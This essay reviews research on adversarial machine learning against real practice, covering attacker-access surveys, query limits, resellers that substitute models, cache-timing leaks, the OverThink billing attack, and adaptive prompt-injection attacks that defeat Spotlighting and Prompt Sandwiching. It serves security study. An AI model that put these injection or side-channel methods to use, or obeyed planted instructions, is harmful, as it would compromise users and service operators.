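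A 2021 competition shows why the effort behind an attack is hard to measure. Contestants had to modify ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fully succeeded. The winners, two professional security researchers, used only 320 queries but finished on day 42. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Another team used 9,982 queries, apparently because it automated most of the work. Researchers often compare attacks by their number of queries, which favors the winners, but an attacker who pays for expert time might prefer either of the other two approaches.

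### What 88 papers studied

Apruzzese and colleagues also read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 72% were about attacks, 89% tested only neural networks, and 63% used images. Only 20% included an experiment on a system in real use.

This last figure counts against the idea that researchers simply follow products, because most of them still attacked models they had built themselves after companies had been selling prediction services for years. Products did influence which real systems the others chose, since they used ones that a company let them query or download. None of the 88 papers attacked a deployed system like Facebook's, where outsiders can't directly observe the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute this to the confidentiality agreements that protect such systems.

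The count can't show how many papers assumed an attacker who sees scores rather than only labels. Apruzzese and colleagues recorded what the attacker sees in each paper but refused to draw trends from it, because the papers described their attackers too differently. For example, a white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another.

They did notice that papers on poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training data, became more common in 2021. They suspect the cause was a 2020 survey that found companies worried most about poisoning. If so, practitioners can influence research without changing any product. The influence was limited, though. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still reports that most attack research concerns evasion, or getting a finished model to make mistakes, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and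 theft of their models.

Practitioners' worries are an uncertain guide to real threats, so it is more useful to ask them what their systems allow. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) recounts that most engineers in a 2020 survey lacked the skills to secure their systems. It also cites a set of interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about.

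### The access that 271 practitioners reported

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack: evasion, poisoning, backdoors, model theft, membership inference, and inferring general properties of the training data.

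For every kind of attack, some systems in the sample gave outsiders the access it needs. The most common arrangement (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs and see outputs, and the next (25.1%) gave them no access. Only 4.1% of participants reported the access that a white-box evasion attack needs. Dropping the requirement for the model's weights raised the figure to 34.6%.

Researchers often assumed too powerful an attacker. In a review of 16 poisoning papers, 13 let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three allowed more. Grosse and colleagues estimate that fewer than 11% of survey participants took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, where a stranger could tamper with it. About 30% used no public data. Even a company that uses a lot of public data probably draws on many sources, and an attacker is unlikely to control them all.

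Research on backdoors matched practice better on fine-tuning. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models they had obtained from someone else, and 12 of 32 backdoor papers studied this. In this situation, an attacker can hide a behavior in the original model without touching the company's own data. This threat exists because so many developers publish models for others to build on.

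### Queries needed and queries allowed

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that attacks need with the number that systems allow. The attack figures come from earlier surveys of 11 evasion papers and 40 papers on model theft.

| Number of queries | Evasion papers that need this many | Theft papers that need this many | Participants whose systems allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|
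| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Most attacks need between 100 and 100,000 queries, while most systems allow fewer than 100 or have no limit. Grosse and colleagues therefore recommend studying attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

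The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 5,000 queries also works on any system with a higher limit. Adding up the last column shows that an attack that needs 100 queries fits within the limits of about 29% of participants' systems, and one that needs 100,000 fits within those of about 17%. Making an attack a thousand times more efficient would therefore less than double the number of systems it can reach. Getting well below 100 queries would help more, since up to 44% of systems would then be within reach.

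The attacks of 2016 to 2018 needed far fewer queries when a service returned confidence scores than when it returned only labels. A limit of 10,000 queries may therefore stop an attacker who receives only labels but not one who also receives scores. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask about confidence scores in their survey but dropped the question after test participants found it too specific.

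Practitioners who knew more about security did not give outsiders less access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a company's business model, its industry or the system's purpose may matter more. This fits the history of commercial language models. OpenAI gave commercial reasons for closing its fine-tuning service, and Google promoted log-probabilities as a convenience for developers.

The participants were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, who described their own systems. They answered between April and July 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, but the researchers excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Over half of the participants used data with no more than 1,000 features per example, far fewer than a typical photograph contains. Like the count of papers from 2019 to 2021, the survey mostly describes the kinds of AI used before chatbots.

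Some assumptions about attackers' access that were generous at the time of the survey are ordinary now. In the survey, 7.7% of participants said that anyone could obtain their model, whereas anyone can now download Llama or Kimi. Franco sent thousands of harmful requests to Claude through a standard account. The gap between assumed and actual access remains in older uses of machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are still impractical against network intrusion detectors. Outsiders have neither the weights nor a way to query the detector, so they are more likely to change their traffic blindly.

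### A count of 120 studies of language-model services

A newer count covers language models that companies sell as services. Zhou and colleagues searched four databases for work up to June 2026, found 1,487 unique records, and kept 91. They added 29 more by following citations and running targeted searches on topics that seemed neglected. Of the resulting 120 studies, 52 cover attacks, 50 cover defenses, and 18 are measurements or benchmarks. One researcher classified all of them, and a second independently classified 30. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

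| What the study tries to protect or attack | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behavior, for example against jailbreaks and planted instructions | 53 | 44.2% |
| The privacy of users and training data | 46 | 38.3% |
| The secrecy of the model and of developers' instructions | 25 | 20.8% |
| Service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability | 16 | 13.3% |

Some studies belong to more than one group. Service integrity means customers get the model they paid for and an accurate bill. Accountability includes watermarks that help identify text written by a model.

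The true imbalance is probably larger, because Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies of model behavior, which are numerous, but tried to find everything on the smaller topics. They also left out work on altering open weights, such as TAR. Because of these choices, the low count of studies on customers who fine-tune a model (three) means little. Very recent papers are also underrepresented.

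Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 (64.3%) included a production service, compared with 15 of the 50 defenses (30%). Zhou and colleagues also recorded who could install each defense, which explains most of the difference. Customers could install 20 of the defenses, and researchers tested 12 of these (60%) on a production service, nearly the same share as for attacks. Only the company that runs the model could install the other 30. Researchers tested just three of those on a production service, and all three came from the companies themselves: OpenAI's training to rank instructions by their source, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and Google's text watermark.

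Academics test defenses on products when they can, but they need a company's cooperation to test a defense that changes the model or the server.

The 64.3% isn't comparable to the 20% of papers that used a real system in 2019 to 2021, because Zhou and colleagues considered only research on services, while Apruzzese and colleagues counted all research on attacking machine learning at four conferences.

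A third count, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), classifies 116 papers and reports the least research on the threats it rates most severe, such as agents that secretly cooperate and attacks that corrupt an agent's long-term memory. Adding 22 papers from the most recent year barely changed the result. But the severity ratings are the survey's own, and an attack's severity is hard to rate when few people have studied it.

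### Services that substitute another model

A company that sells access to a model can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Of the 31 services tested, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights.

The auditors sent the same prompts to the service and to their own copy of the model, then tested whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. A difference does not prove fraud, since a company may have compressed the weights or changed a setting. The test also requires a copy of the model, which customers of GPT-6 or Claude don't have, so they can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

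This threat also affects security research. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access to their models in some countries, including China, and many researchers there use unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 services, each advertised as a particular model, from three of the resellers. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity, and three more gave suspicious results. On medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.8% of the time, while the resellers' versions were right about 37% of the time.

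Some of the resellers' models also seemed safer than the official ones, while others scored almost twice as high for harmfulness. Someone who tests a jailbreak through such a reseller may therefore publish a success rate for a model she never attacked. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to disclose their use of resellers but don't blame them for it. Here, a company's decision about where to sell its model affected which model researchers tested rather than what kind of attacker they imagined.

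Zhou and colleagues called the dishonest provider "almost unstudied" in November 2026, but their search had ended in June, and several papers on the subject appeared between July and October. One of them, *API-TAIL* (2026), uses text alone to look for services that substitute a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, and was tested on nearly 144,000 responses. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests its method for checking resellers on 16 models.

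The main difficulty is catching dishonest companies without accusing honest ones. An honest company may add instructions to every prompt, which changes the model's writing. *AgentProv* (2026) found that this could cause false alarms in text-based tests, so it compares the tools a model chooses instead. Compression is also hard to detect in some models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of services that ran the same model at different numerical precision. With eight queries, its method could perfectly separate the two versions of one Qwen model, but for a DeepSeek model it scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing.

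### Shared caches and inflated bills

Two customers of the same service can affect each other without communicating. After the service processes a long prompt, it can store some of the intermediate results and reuse them for the next prompt that begins the same way, so the second prompt gets a faster response.

Suppose a lawyer's prompt begins with the name of a company her client secretly plans to buy. Another customer can send prompts that begin with different company names and time the responses. An unusually fast response suggests that the API has cached that name from somebody's recent prompt. Zhou and colleagues report that an audit of 17 commercial APIs in late 2024 found such caches at eight companies, seven of which shared them among customers.

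Attackers can also run up a customer's bill, because customers pay for a model's hidden reasoning as well as its answers. In an attack called OverThink, the attacker plants a difficult but irrelevant puzzle in a web page that the model will read. The model works on the puzzle but gives the same answer as before, so the customer sees nothing wrong with it and pays for the extra reasoning. On one set of questions, the attack slowed the model by up to 46 times. None of the 50 defenses that Zhou and colleagues reviewed addresses this kind of attack.

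### Which gaps release decisions explain

Researchers neglected model substitution partly because of companies' secrecy. The signature that Finlayson and colleagues proposed would reveal a substituted model, but it needs log-probabilities, which companies have restricted. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many other methods need a model's internal activations or an honest report from the company, so it tries to identify models from the summaries of their reasoning. But the 2026 tests show that text alone is often enough to detect a substitution, and researchers could have sent the same queries years earlier. A likelier reason for the neglect is that researchers who study jailbreaks and stolen models are used to treating the company as the party to protect, which makes it easy to overlook the company as a possible attacker.

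Cache leaks depend on product design. Companies added shared caches to save computing power. Zhou and colleagues found four attack and measurement studies on spying through side effects such as response times, all from 2024 or 2025. Three demonstrated leaks on real services, since an attacker needs only an account and a way to time responses. Researchers therefore began studying this feature fairly quickly. Defenses lag because only the company that runs the servers can separate its customers' caches. Zhou and colleagues found just one defense against spying by other customers, and its developers had tested it only on open-source server software.

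Limited access does not explain why researchers neglect attacks that inflate customers' bills. These attacks require no more access than any other planted instruction, and customers can see the number of tokens on their own bills. Zhou and colleagues point out that no public benchmark covers these attacks. Jailbreaks have had HarmBench and JailbreakBench since 2024, so a new paper on them can easily compare its results with earlier ones. Overcharging may also seem dull next to getting a model to explain how to make a weapon. Customers can limit some of the damage by capping a model's output, but a low cap would also cut off difficult work.

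### Broad threat models and changing products

Researchers may not be getting much closer to solving even the well-studied threats. Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking and defending language models is becoming harder to evaluate, partly because its threat models have become very broad.

In research on images, researchers might let an attacker change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. No real attacker has to respect that limit, but it let researchers compare two defenses under the same conditions. A jailbreak can be any text of any length, and some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. When two papers allow different attacks, comparing their success rates does little to show which defense is better.

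It is unclear which results should count. A model that obeys a request to repeat a harmful sentence has produced harmful text, but the attacker already had the sentence. Researchers often have another language model judge the answers. If a defense filters answers in much the same way as the judge, the judge will also miss the harmful answers that the defense lets through, so the defense can get a nearly perfect score without being safe.

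Rando and colleagues also blame companies that change their models without saying so. If a jailbreak's success rate falls over a year, the company may have made the model safer in general, added a filter or blocked that one jailbreak. Dated versions, such as OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, help until the company retires them, but researchers can't tell from the version whether the filters around the model have changed.

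This is a strong argument against ranking defenses by success rates from different papers, but it is less convincing as a claim that the field makes no progress. The attack on logit bias led OpenAI and Google to change their APIs within months, and the attack on encrypted reasoning stopped working after the researchers reported it. Each attack involved a specific secret and a specific feature, so everyone could agree on what success meant.

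### Twelve defenses against a determined attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and let her adapt to each defense instead of limiting her. They defeated all 12 defenses they tried, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

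Two of the defenses were meant to stop planted instructions. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses. The researchers then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the attack, keeping the versions that worked best, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the agent treats the check as part of that request.

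The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

Carlini and Tramèr worked on both this paper and the one by Rando and colleagues, and the two are easier to reconcile than they first appear. One good attack is enough to show that a defense fails, so the attacker's budget hardly matters, but showing that one defense is better than another requires testing both under the same limits. Nasr and colleagues showed that defenses fail, and they warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses. They also say that they did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break. A company choosing a defense would want to know this, since a safeguard that takes an attacker a week to break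 may be worth having.

### The case for studying cheap, ordinary attacks

Companies have to choose which attacks to prepare for. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 discussion on Twitter that adversarial examples were a low priority because many more common attacks already got past detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that researchers weigh costs in the same way:

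expected loss = probability of the attack × damage if it succeeds

Suppose a sophisticated attack would cost a company $1 million but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is $1,000 a year. A crude attack that succeeds every week and costs $20,000 each time adds up to about $1 million a year. The company should deal with the crude attack first, even if only the sophisticated one would make an interesting paper.

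The weakness of this argument is that the probability can change quickly. A company may publish its model's weights, or someone may turn a difficult attack into a simple program. Grosse and colleagues warn against relying on settings that a company can easily change, such as a limit on queries. One skilled person may also spend weeks finding a jailbreak prompt that thousands of others can paste into a chat window. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 212 malicious services on underground markets. These services used either jailbroken commercial models or models without safeguards, so their customers didn't need to know how to break a model.

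Apruzzese and colleagues accept that academics should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but object when reviewers reject a defense merely because it assumes a weaker attacker. One of their own reviewers thought it reasonable to design a defense for attackers who can only send queries, but not one that fails once attackers know about it.

The disagreement about gradients matters less for chatbots than it did for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. The strongest attacks known to researchers are therefore becoming more like those ordinary criminals can carry out, since both may consist of a well-written message. They still differ in how much effort went into the message, which researchers seldom report. The phishing competition is a reason to record working hours as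 well as queries.

Ordinary attacks are also harder for academics to study than extreme ones. Anyone with Llama's weights can run a gradient attack, but only companies have records of what real attackers try. Apruzzese and colleagues could describe Facebook's defenses because one of them worked at Meta, and they could examine the phishing pages because a security company shared its logs. Academics who want to study how people misuse Claude or ChatGPT need similar records from Anthropic or OpenAI, so studying ordinary attacks would make them more dependent on what companies choose to release.
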